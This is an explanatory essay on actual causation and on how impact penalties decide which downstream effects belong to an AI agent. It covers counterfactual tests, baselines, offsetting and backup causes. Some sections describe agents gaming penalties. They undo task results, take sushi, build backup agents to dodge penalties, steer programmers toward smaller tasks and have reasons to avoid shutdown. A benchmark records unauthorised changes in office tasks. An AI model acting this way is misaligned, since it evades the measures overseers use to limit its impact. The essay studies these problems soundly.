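# Actual causation and which downstream effects belong to an AI agent

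## What it means to ask which effects are an AI agent's

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and another that it in fact caused, such as a spark and the fire it started. Philosophers want to know what this relation consists in, and courts usually have to establish it before they can hold anyone liable for a harm. Designers of AI agents (systems that take actions, such as sending emails or moving objects, in pursuit of a goal) have a version of the same problem. Many events follow anything an agent does. To write a rule that limits, penalises or assigns responsibility for the agent's impact, designers must specify which of those events are the agent's effects.

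Suppose a small forest fire breaks out in California, and an AI agent had something to do with it. The agent might have lit the fire itself. It might have persuaded a camper to light it, or provoked the camper unintentionally but foreseeably. It might have started a fairly long chain of events that ended with the camper lighting the fire. Or it might have sent an email one second late, and through a butterfly effect that delay led, months later, to a fire that would not otherwise have started.

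In every version, the forest burns if the agent acts as it did and doesn't burn otherwise. Almost everyone would count the fire as the agent's effect if the agent lit it, but almost nobody would if the agent only sent a late email. Where between these cases does the fire stop being the agent's effect?

The length of the causal chain can't be the whole answer. If an agent could somehow work out where the late email would lead, and delayed it in order to burn the forest, it would seem to be an arsonist, even though the chain is just as long. Daniel Filan put a similar pair of cases to the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna on the podcast AXRP (2021). He suggested that if an agent's action leaves the Earth's weather different a year from now, that probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but that it should count if the agent deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city. Krakovna doubted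 that any measure could usefully distinguish such cases while staying neutral about what humans value. If she is right, a theory of causation alone won't determine which fires are the agent's.

### Why AI safety needs an answer

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the problem its standard example. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. Since the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but then there are the electrical sockets and the walls, and nobody can list everything in advance. So the designer might charge the robot for changing the world at all. An impact penalty does this by subtracting a term from the agent's reward:

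$$R'(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $a_t$ is the agent's action. The baseline $b_t$ is the state against which the penalty measures change, $d$ is a distance between the two states, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, similarly divide the design problem into a baseline, a measure of difference, and a model of the world that predicts an action's effects.

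The formula has no explicit term for causation, so the causal theory comes in with the choice of $b_t$. Amodei and colleagues point out that if the baseline is the starting state, the agent will resist every change, including those that nature and other people make. They next suggest comparing the actual world with the one that would have followed if the robot had stood still, so that only changes attributable to the robot remain. But this comparison counts every difference that $d$ registers against the agent, whether it came about through a fire the agent set or an email it sent late.

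Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) write in *SafeLife 1.0* that a full account of an agent's effects requires "theories of causality and moral responsibility", which they put beyond the scope of their paper. They instead use a heuristic for one small world, a grid on which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules while an agent adds and removes cells. They let the grid run without the agent and sample 1,000 successive states. Then they do the same from the point where the agent finished, and measure how much the average density of each kind of cell differs between the two runs. This is reasonable on a grid because the experimenters can rerun it at will and it contains no other agents, but neither condition holds in an office.

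Developers of deployed agents have mostly turned to written rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, tells the assistant to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. Its examples include spending money, sending emails, deleting files and delegating to a sub-agent, "which may itself incur further side effects". The quoted clause extends the chain of effects to those of the sub-agent, and the passage doesn't specify where the chain ends.

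A benchmark has to stop tracing an agent's effects somewhere, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) stops at the earliest point available, the changes the agent itself makes. Its test, SABench, gives language models 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and compares every change a model makes with a list of the changes the user authorised. Of 2,211 runs by eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 15.2% contained at least one unauthorised change. In a typical case, an agent reschedules a meeting as asked but also sends unrequested invitations to outside partners. The benchmark counts the invitations against the agent, but not their consequences, such as a partner rebooking a flight and missing a funeral. This is a good way to get a reliable number, because nobody disputes that the agent made the change, but it avoids the question of which later effects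 are the agent's.

### Causing, being responsible, being to blame

That 15.2% measures how often something happens. Whether one agent's stray email lost a particular customer is a different question, and philosophers mark the difference by distinguishing general from actual causation. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives "smoking causes lung cancer" as a general claim. The corresponding actual claim is that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. The general claim can be true while the one about David is false, if something else caused his cancer. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of causation, notes that every existing framework defines general causation precisely, but that a universal definition of actual causation remains elusive and some authors have stopped looking for one.

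Causing something is also different from being responsible for it. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes two models of responsibility, each with a condition about control and a condition about knowledge. On the negligence model, the party must have caused the damage, and the consequence must have been reasonably foreseeable. On the culpability model, the party must have chosen the action freely and actually known the relevant facts. If the agent that provoked the camper by accident caused the fire, it may be responsible on the negligence model, because the camper's reaction was predictable, but not on the culpability model, because the agent did not foresee it. Intention is a further question, and this agent did not want a fire, unlike the one that talked the camper into starting one.

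Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes several of these. It lists factors that affect how much weight a potential harm should get, including the counterfactual impact of Claude's action (low if the information is freely available anyway), whether Claude is the proximate cause or only helped a human who did the harm, and how responsible Claude is, for instance if someone deceived it. These factors can conflict. If a user tricks a model into deleting a firm's only backups, the model directly causes a loss that would not have happened otherwise, but much of the responsibility lies with the user. Anthropic also holds that a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches lockpicking to a future burglar, though both may have done wrong. A theory of actual causation supplies one input to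 that ranking but should not be expected to produce it alone.

### Structural causal models

Much of the formal work on actual causation uses structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations relating them. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, while the equations determine the values of the rest, called endogenous variables. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable and represents a particular situation. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value. Solving the equations again then shows what would have happened if the variable had taken that value.

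Here is a small model. A cleaning robot moves a vase from a shelf to the edge of a table. A door slams, the table shakes, and the vase tips off and breaks. Let $A = 1$ if the agent (the robot) moves the vase, $D = 1$ if the door slams, $T = 1$ if the vase tips off the table and $B = 1$ if it breaks, with 0 for "no" in each case. Two exogenous variables, $U_A$ and $U_D$, stand for whatever makes the robot move the vase and whatever makes the door slam. The equations are:

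$$A = U_A, \qquad D = U_D, \qquad T = A \times D, \qquad B = T$$

In the actual context both exogenous variables are 1, so everything else is 1 too. Now intervene and set $A$ to 0. The door still slams, since the equation for $D$ does not involve $A$. But $T = 0 \times 1 = 0$, so $B = 0$ and the vase survives. The other interventions go the same way:

| | $A$ | $D$ | $T$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
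| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot leaves the vase alone ($A \leftarrow 0$) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Door stays quiet ($D \leftarrow 0$) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone steadies the vase ($T \leftarrow 0$) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vase lands on a cushion ($B \leftarrow 0$) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row shows how the equations differ from ordinary algebra, where $B = T$ would let one infer $T = 0$ from $B = 0$. Here an intervention changes only what is downstream of it, so a cushion on the floor does not keep the vase on the table.

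In Halpern's notation, a causal model is a pair $M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{F})$. The signature $\mathcal{S} = (\mathcal{U}, \mathcal{V}, \mathcal{R})$ lists the exogenous variables $\mathcal{U}$, the endogenous variables $\mathcal{V}$ and the range $\mathcal{R}$ of values that each can take, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains the equations. Halpern considers only acyclic models, the ones without feedback loops, so that each context $\vec{u}$ yields exactly one solution. $M_{X \leftarrow x}$ is the model that results from setting $X$ to $x$. The expression $(M, \vec{u}) \models \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true in that model and context, and $(M, \vec{u}) \models [X \leftarrow x]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ would be true there if $X$ were set to $x$. For the vase,

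$$(M, \vec{u}) \models [A \leftarrow 0](B = 0)$$

or in words: had the robot left the vase alone, it would not have broken. This is counterfactual dependence, which lawyers call the but-for test.

The door passes the same test, since $[D \leftarrow 0](B = 0)$ also holds. The model does not determine whether the robot or the door is to blame. If there is no draught, so that $U_D = 0$, the same equations give $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, and the vase sits unharmed on the edge of the table. The equations express the general knowledge that vases on table edges fall when doors slam, and the context applies it to a particular vase.

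Researchers also build such models from the records of real systems. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing failures in groups of AI agents, uses a variable for each message the agents sent. It also uses one for each required message that never came, such as an order to halt, so an omission can be a cause.

### What a rule has to get right

Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of actual causation is the "right" one, so he aims to show that a definition is useful. A rule for picking out an AI agent's effects is useful, roughly, if it gives sensible verdicts on clear cases, does not reward the agent for rerouting effects, stays stable when the description changes, and can be computed.

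The cases at the ends of the range are clear. The fire the agent lit and the hurricane it steered are its effects, but the fire that grew out of an innocently late email should not count as its effect. If a rule gets these cases wrong, doing well on the camper case doesn't make up for it, and reasonable people disagree about that case anyway.

Philosophers can mostly ignore rerouting, because the characters in their examples are not optimising against the definition, but an AI agent in training may be. If harm is penalised less when it arrives by a certain route, training will favour that route. For example, excusing the agent from every fire that somebody else lights seems fair if it provoked the camper by accident, but creates a loophole for an agent that did so on purpose. Naiff and Goel describe a technical version. Some impact penalties apply when an agent gains the ability to reach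 new states or goals. The agent can avoid such a penalty by building a second agent that gains the ability instead, because the penalty depends only on the first agent's states and actions. OpenAI addresses a similar danger with a flat rule that an assistant delegating work must ensure its sub-agents, and theirs in turn, stay within the same agreed scope.

A rule for deciding which effects are an agent's should give the same verdicts when a case is redescribed, unless the new description adds or removes something relevant. This requirement is hard to make precise, because it depends on what counts as relevant. Amodei and colleagues observe that a designer may represent a spinning fan as a constant feature of a room or as a constantly changing one, and an impact penalty should not depend on that choice. Naiff and Goel repeat a case in which an agent's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and,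 over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human being is trivial by comparison. In the vase model, one can drop $T$ and write $B = A \times D$, and a good rule should return the same verdict on the robot as before. One can also drop the door and write $B = A$, but then the door cannot be a cause of anything. This second change removes a relevant fact about the case, so the verdicts may change.

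Then someone has to compute the answer, either the agent while it is choosing or an investigator afterwards. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method that provably finds all the actual causes of an event and nothing else. It uses one version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which applies the but-for test while holding certain other variables fixed. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the model. Woydt and colleagues found it practical for up to 15 variables on random models whose variables are all true or false. A single run in SABench can last 16 steps, so a model with one variable per step could exceed that size before it includes any events outside the agent.

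## Counterfactual dependence: comparing the world with and without the action

The robot in the vase model passed the but-for test, because the vase stayed whole under an intervention that kept it on its shelf. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on that test in *Causation* (1973). He took the test from David Hume, who wrote that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lewis then explained what such a sentence means.

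Lewis imagines possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone, and ranks them by how closely they resemble the actual one. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. Now take two distinct events, $c$ and $e$, that both occurred. Then $e$ causally depends on $c$ if $e$ would not have occurred without $c$:

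$$\neg O(c) \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg O(e)$$

Here $O(c)$ is the proposition that $c$ occurs, and the boxed arrow stands for "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...".

The closest world without $c$ typically shares the actual past until just before $c$, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. Suppose falling air pressure moves a barometer needle and then brings a storm. If the needle had stayed put, the pressure would still have fallen and the storm would still have come, because the past is held fixed. This rules out reasoning backward from a still needle to steady pressure, and from there to no storm. Structural causal models give the same answer, since an intervention on the needle doesn't change the equation for the pressure.

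For Lewis, dependence is enough for causation but isn't required. One event causes another if a chain of dependences connects them, even if the last event would have happened without the first. He also declines to single out one cause as "the" cause, so on his theory the late email is as much a cause of the forest fire as a match would be. He does describe a narrower relation, control. Someone controls an outcome when the outcome depends on what they do and what they do depends on which outcome they want. The fire depends on when the innocent agent sent the email, but the agent didn't control the fire, because it would have sent the email at the same moment whether or not it wanted the forest to burn.

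Courts treat the but-for test as a minimum requirement for causation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the defendant had sold heroin to a man who died after a binge on several drugs. A statute imposed at least twenty years in prison if death "results from" the drug. Medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but could not say that the man would have lived without it. The Court held that contributing was not enough, at least where the heroin would not have killed him by itself. A small contribution can still pass the test. For example, poison causes the death of a man weakened by disease if he would have survived without the poison. In the Court's baseball example, a home run by the first batter produces a 1–0 victory, but it would be odd to say that it produced a 5–2 victory, since the team would have won anyway.

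The method is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", as the Court put it in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), quoted in the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*. With a heroin sale, it is fairly clear which thing to change. It is less clear with an AI agent, which may act thousands of times, because one could remove its latest action, all its actions, or the agent itself.

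### From a yes-or-no test to a penalty

The standard impact penalty turns the but-for test into a quantity. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a website about AI alignment, makes the penalty proportional to an expected distance:

$$\text{penalty}(\pi) \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert (o \mid \pi) - (o \mid \pi_0) \rVert\,\big]$$

The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and $\pi_0$ is a null policy, usually one that does nothing. Each policy leads to an outcome $o$. The bars denote the distance between the two outcomes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over whatever is uncertain.

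To recover the but-for test, let the outcome be a single fact, with $e = 1$ if the vase breaks and $e = 0$ if it doesn't. The distance is then $|e(\pi) - e(\pi_0)|$. If nothing is left to chance, this is 1 when the vase's fate depends on whether the agent follows $\pi$ or $\pi_0$, and 0 otherwise. With many facts, each given a weight $w_i$, the distance becomes

$$\sum_i w_i \, |e_i(\pi) - e_i(\pi_0)|$$

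which is the total weight of everything that depends counterfactually on the policy.

That total includes events the agent prevents and effects its designer wanted. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, rely on the task reward to offset the penalty for the wanted effects. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette should exceed the penalty for breaking them. If an agent saves a few seconds by walking through a vase, the reward for the time saved should not exceed the penalty for breaking the vase. The causal comparison counts both breakages as effects of the agent's actions, and only the size of the reward distinguishes them.

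Chance complicates the formula. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of visits, whatever the robot does. If the designer simulates the two worlds independently, they disagree about the vase with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, and the robot pays for something it had no part in. One remedy is to compare probabilities instead. Lewis later extended his theory in this way, so that $e$ depends on $c$ if the chance of $e$ would have been much lower without $c$. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose a penalty of this kind:

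$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

$X$ is the event that someone turns the AI on. $V_w$ lists the values of millions or billions of varied quantities in world $w$, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The clumsy visitor's effect now cancels out. Unfortunately, so would the effect of a robot that caught the vase whenever the visitor was about to break it, and broke it just as often on other visits. The probability of a broken vase would stay at 10%, even though the robot had determined whether each of those vases broke.

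Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, suggest keeping chance events the same in both worlds, so that a visitor who was going to stumble anyway stumbles in both. This gives the right verdict on both robots. But a programmer can replay the same chance events only in a simulation, and the researchers say it is unclear how to do this elsewhere.

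### Three baselines in one restaurant

A small example, which combines two test environments from the 2018 paper, shows how much depends on the baseline. A robot works beside a conveyor belt in a restaurant. The belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who will eat it at step 2. It also carries a vase, which will fall off the end and break at step 3 unless the robot removes it. The robot's task is to remove the vase, which it does at step 1. It carelessly breaks a cup at step 2 and does nothing at step 3.

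The distance is the number of these three facts that differ: whether the customer has eaten the dish, whether the vase is broken, and whether the cup is broken. The table's top row shows what actually happened. Each row below it shows the comparison state under one baseline, with the resulting penalty in brackets.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | no change | dish eaten, cup broken | dish eaten, cup broken | |
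| Starting state | no change (0) | no change (2) | no change (2) | 4 |
| Inaction | no change (0) | dish eaten (1) | dish eaten, vase broken (2) | 3 |
| Stepwise inaction | no change (0) | dish eaten (1) | dish eaten, cup broken (0) | 1 |

The starting-state baseline compares the world before the robot acts with the world after, so it isn't a but-for test, and it penalizes the robot when the customer eats lunch. The robot can reduce that penalty by taking the dish away. When Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents on a grid version of the restaurant, two of the three kinds of penalty they tried led the agents to do this with the starting-state baseline. None did with either inaction baseline.

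The inaction baseline applies the but-for test to the robot's whole policy. The robot gets no penalty for the lunch, because the customer eats it either way. It gets a penalty for the cup at steps 2 and 3, and at step 3 also for the vase, which is intact only because the robot did its job.

The stepwise inaction baseline applies the test to each action separately, taking the robot's earlier actions as given. The robot is penalized for the cup only once, at step 2, because by step 3 the cup is broken in both worlds. It is never penalized for rescuing the vase, because the vase is whole in both worlds at step 1 and off the belt in both by step 3.

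"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. In the restaurant it means the robot stands idle, but Armstrong and Levinstein compare with a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. The two worlds can differ, since an idle robot in a doorway still blocks the door. Their version requires a real chance that the AI stays off, so they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it.

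### Comparing options instead of facts

Counting facts requires a list of facts, which is what designers wanted to avoid. From 2018 researchers tried comparing what the agent could still do in each world. Relative reachability, the measure in Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, averages the loss of access to every possible state $s$:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \max\{0,\; R(b_t, s) - R(s_t, s)\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible states, $s_t$ is the actual state, $b_t$ is the baseline state, and $R(x, y)$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how readily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. Breaking a hundred vases closes off more states than breaking one, so it costs more. Attainable utility preservation replaces states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of arbitrary goals. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, state its penalty for taking action $a$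 in state $s$ as

$$\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{R_i \in \mathcal{R}} \big| Q^*_{R_i}(s, a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s, \varnothing) \big|$$

where $\varnothing$ is doing nothing and $Q^*_{R_i}(s,a)$ is how well the agent could pursue goal $R_i$ after taking $a$. Both measures keep the but-for structure.

Turner and colleagues also ask why a designer would want such a penalty. They model a designer who will reveal the true goal later, so the agent should keep its options open until then. One version of their solution includes a term for the idle world, but that term has the same value whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which policy is best. An agent that only needs to keep its options open therefore doesn't need to know which effects are its own.

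That question matters when other people are present. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for staying able to do future tasks. Without a baseline, the agent took the customer's sushi in every episode, because a future task might involve sushi. When they stopped rewarding it for staying able to do tasks that would have become impossible anyway, it left the sushi alone.

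These experiments used small grids, and the 2018 agents had a perfect simulator for predicting what would happen if they did nothing. A language model answering a company's email has no such simulator. SABench, the benchmark of office tasks, doesn't need one because its baseline is, in effect, what the user permitted rather than what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

### Effects already under way

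Suppose the robot puts a vase on the belt at step 1, and the vase breaks at step 3. The stepwise baseline assigns no penalty for the breakage. At step 1 the vase is whole in both worlds. At step 3 the idle world branches off from a state in which the vase is already on the belt, so the vase breaks in both worlds.

Krakovna and colleagues repair this with inaction rollouts, which are simulations of what would follow if the agent did nothing more. One rollout starts from the actual state $s_t$ and another from the baseline state $b_t$, and the penalty compares them at every later step:

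$$(1 - \gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, d\big(I^k(s_t),\, I^k(b_t)\big)$$

$I^k(s)$ is the state that $k$ idle steps lead to from $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later differences count for less. In the first rollout, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks. In the second, it never gets onto the belt. The penalty therefore applies at step 1, to the action that set the breakage in motion. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the three-fact distance, the penalty is $\gamma^2$, or about 0.98. The robot that took its vase off the belt now also receives a penalty of 0.98 for the rescue.

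However, rollouts introduce a new error because they assume that the agent does nothing after each action. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door saves the vase but doesn't remove the penalty. If the penalty counts every difference from the world where the agent does nothing, closing the door even adds to it, because by then the vase breaks in that world.

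So an agent that closes the door is penalized for a breakage that never happens. This creates a bad incentive and gets causation wrong, since an agent can't have caused an event that didn't occur. The plain inaction baseline handles the case correctly because, with the door closed, the vase is whole in both worlds. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to it.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise the same objection about an agent that jumps and, in the rollout, can't prepare to land. They suggest that the rollout from the actual state might follow the agent's own policy, which would take account of the closed door. Their objection stands, but if the other rollout stayed idle, this remedy would also penalize every early action for any cup that the agent was going to break later.

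### Offsetting

The inaction baseline has its own drawback. In the restaurant, it penalizes the robot for the intact vase at every step from step 3 onwards, which adds up to eighteen units if the shift lasts twenty steps. If the robot instead collects its reward for removing the vase, then puts it back on the belt and it breaks at step 5, the robot is penalized for the vase only at steps 3 and 4. Undoing the intended result to return to the baseline is called offsetting, and several of the agents in the 2018 experiments learned to do it. Leike, Martic and colleagues had already warned in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) that an agent might reach its goal and then restore the default outcome. In Arbital's example, an AI cures cancer, then takes measures to keep the world's death rate where it was.

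The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, because the robot is penalized for the rescue at most once and gains nothing by reversing it. But closing the front door is also offsetting, and we want the robot to do that. Neither baseline captures the difference between the two cases, which is that saving the vase is the goal of the robot's task, while opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop.

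Krakovna and colleagues would reward the robot at every step at which the vase is whole. As long as this reward exceeds the penalty, the robot has no reason to put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore the side effects of the state it is rewarded for. Many tasks have no final state to reward, and an agent that receives more reward with every step has a reason to avoid shutdown.

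Their alternative uses a causal graph of the task. The designer would forbid the agent to interfere with the consequences of reaching the goal and let it undo anything else, so the robot could close the door but not put the vase back. This separates the two cases well if someone can supply the graph, but it is less convincing when the goal has bad consequences. Arbital imagines an AI that paints every car pink with self-replicating nanomachines. The owners' surprise and the spread of the nanomachines both follow from the paint job, so the rule would forbid the AI to halt the spread. Offsetting remains unsolved, as Lindner and colleagues conclude.

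### When doing nothing is harmful

Lindner and colleagues also point out that inaction isn't always safe. If an agent driving on a motorway does nothing, the car crashes. The stepwise baseline then contains a crash at every moment, so an agent that lets go of the wheel matches the baseline exactly and receives no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reply to this kind of worry by saying that a baseline describes what happens by default, and an agent doesn't cause bad default outcomes. That is reasonable for the customer's lunch but not for the car, because the crash is the default only once the agent is driving. Comparing with a world in which nobody deployed the agent and a human drove would attribute the crash to the agent. The objection therefore holds against the stepwise baseline and any other baseline that begins with the agent already driving.

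Two more of their criticisms concern the penalty rather than the but-for test. First, an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. This is a serious problem for a penalty meant to be neutral about values, but the AI would cause either release, and the mistake is in how the penalty weighs them. Second, the weight $\lambda$ is hard to set. A designer who lowers it in steps from a high value may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

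Their remaining objection does apply to the test itself. In a chaotic system, almost any action changes almost everything, so the penalty either stops the agent from acting or, at a lower weight, fails to single out the harm. Comparing probabilities might help, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method that did so. In 2023, Naiff and Goel still called a formal definition of low impact elusive. The test can also find too few effects. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other stops, so each can correctly calculate that its own actions make almost no difference.

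## Backup causes and duplicate causes

Suppose the task that Arbital's two AIs share changes the world by 100 units, whether both of them do it or only one. Let $W(a, b)$ be the size of the change, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if agents A and B act and 0 if they stay idle. Then

$$W(1,1) = W(1,0) = W(0,1) = 100, \qquad W(0,0) = 0$$

Agents A and B each compare the actual world with the one in which that agent did nothing, and each finds a difference of 0. If their designer penalises each agent for its own impact, the penalties add up to 0, and the 100 units are attributed to neither agent. Arbital credits this problem to Stuart Armstrong.

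The test removes one agent at a time, and the change depends only on the two of them together.

### Preemption and overdetermination

Philosophers distinguish several versions of this case. In preemption, one cause brings about the effect and cuts off a backup that would otherwise have done so. The preemption is early if the backup's process stops before the main process finishes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two assassins take aim at a dictator. One pulls the trigger, and the other sees this and holds fire. Similarly, suppose a company runs two cleanup agents on one server. Agent A marks a customer's folder as its job and then deletes the folder. Agent B sees the mark and never starts.

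In late preemption, only the effect itself cuts off the backup's process. In the usual example, two children called Suzy and Billy are each aiming a rock at the same bottle. Hers breaks it, and a moment later his flies through the space where the bottle stood. The cleanup agents are in the same position if they don't mark their jobs. Both send a command to delete the folder, A's command reaches the server first, and B's arrives a moment later, when the folder is already gone.

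In symmetric overdetermination, both causes operate and neither preempts the other. For example, two arsonists drop matches in the same dry clearing at the same moment, and either match alone would have burned down the forest. Similarly, if both cleanup agents have listed the folder, and the server waits until midnight and then deletes every folder that at least one agent has listed, the agents overdetermine the deletion.

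A stranger kind is called trumping. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance because of the major's order, since they obey whoever ranks higher. Nothing stops the sergeant's order from reaching them, but it doesn't seem to cause their advance. The same applies to a coding agent that follows only supervisors and receives the same instruction from its supervisor and a fellow agent.

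In Arbital's shared task, each agent is the backup for the half that the other does, so the task contains two cases of early preemption. The classification matters because most people have firm views about preemption. They would say that agent A, not agent B, deleted the folder in the first two cleanup cases. They are less sure about overdetermination, and Lewis refused to use such cases as a test because "I lack firm naive opinions about them". The designer of an impact penalty can't set these cases aside so easily, because the penalty has to assign some number to each agent.

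### Building a backup on purpose

An agent that wants a low penalty has a reason to acquire a backup. Arbital describes an agent that builds a second agent in Round 1 and carries out its own task in Round 2. Suppose that building the backup changes the world by 2 units and the task changes it by 100. The agent's penalty is 100 without a backup, but with one it seems to be 2 in Round 1 and 0 in Round 2, because the backup would have done the task anyway.

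One reply is that building the backup was itself a large impact, because it makes the task's completion inevitable. Whether a penalty includes this impact depends on the baseline. Under the plain inaction baseline, the penalty is the full 102 units, because if the agent had done nothing from the start, there would have been no backup and no completed task. The stepwise baseline misses 100 of these units, because by Round 2 the backup exists whether or not the agent acts in that round. Inaction rollouts restore them. If the agent builds the backup and then does nothing, the backup completes the task, so the penalty in Round 1 is 102.

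In comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, an online discussion of these baselines, Armstrong replies that it isn't enough to penalize the agent for building a second agent. The penalty also has to be larger than the one for not building it. In the simple case above it is, by 2 units, but it may not be for an agent driving along a winding road. At every bend the agent turns the wheel, and the rollout compares this with a world in which it didn't turn and the car crashed. If there are twenty bends at 10 units each, the total penalty is 200 units. An agent that builds a second agent to do the driving is penalized once, for the difference between a completed drive and a crash, and can then do nothing without further penalty. If that difference is less than 200 units, delegating incurs the smaller penalty. A designer might want to forbid second agents altogether, but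 Armstrong doubts that anyone can define what counts as one.

Arbital describes a different problem. If the agent must consider how its work in Round 1 will affect its impact in Round 2, it is minimising impact across tasks. It might then build a system to regulate the weather so that its later actions disturb the weather less, or influence its programmers to give it smaller tasks.

The reply also doesn't solve the original problem, in which neither agent built the other. If the company installed both cleanup agents, each has had a backup from the start, and even the plain inaction baseline gives each an impact of 0. Attributing the 100 units to the company may be a good answer for legal liability, but it leaves both agents without any reason to hold back.

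Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar gap on purpose. In their example, a laser must be aimed at an asteroid heading for Earth, which is too large an impact for a single low-impact AI. So one AI, Alice, calculates the x-coordinate and another, Bob, calculates the y-coordinate. Alice's penalty measures her impact only in worlds where nobody has turned Bob on. In those worlds the laser misses because it has no y-coordinate, so giving the right x-coordinate has little impact. Bob's penalty works the same way, and when both are on, the laser hits. Unlike in a backup case, the deflection depends on each AI, so an ordinary but-for test would count it as an effect of both. But a large effect can still go uncounted when the designer tests each agent in a world without the other. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can go and see whether the other is active.

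### "It would have happened anyway"

The reasoning that lets both cleanup agents off can be written as an argument:

1. The folder's deletion happened.
2. It would have happened even if agent A had not acted.
3. An event is an agent's effect only if it would not have happened without the agent's action.
4. So the deletion is not agent A's effect.

The same argument works for agent B, which leads to the conclusion that the folder is gone although nobody deleted it. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

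Premise 1 is hard to dispute, but premise 3 is false under most theories of causation, including Lewis's and the Halpern–Pearl definition, which uses a modified but-for test. Theories of causal production require a connected process from the action to the effect, whether or not the effect depended on the action. Under the NESS test, an action is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the effect.

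One can reject premise 2 by describing the effect more precisely. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered slightly later and in a slightly different way. If that counts as a different event, the shattering that actually occurred did depend on Suzy. But this approach counts far too many things as causes. In the encyclopedia's example, a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, so the victim's dinner would count as a cause of the death because it affected when and how the victim died.

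The finer description doesn't always help, either. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, describe a case in which the successful cause also delays its rival. Suppose agent A's command deletes a folder and also keeps the server busy, which delays agent B's command. Without A, B's command would have deleted the folder at exactly the same moment. So although A deleted the folder, nothing about the deletion depends on A, not even its timing.

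A designer might instead compare the actual world with one in which both agents stay idle. The pair's effect is then 100 units, but the designer still has to divide them between the agents and decide who belongs in the group. The folder would have survived if A, B and the office printer had all done nothing, but that doesn't make the printer a cause.

### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers think the argument is better than it looks. *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999), a doctoral dissertation, calls it a "dogma" that preemption refutes the simple counterfactual theory. In *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, Northcott (2021) argues that scientific practice gives ample reason to keep a simple version of the theory if possible. Northcott grants that intuitions firmly contradict the theory in some preemption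 cases, but presents new ones in which they do not, and reports that experiments confirm this.

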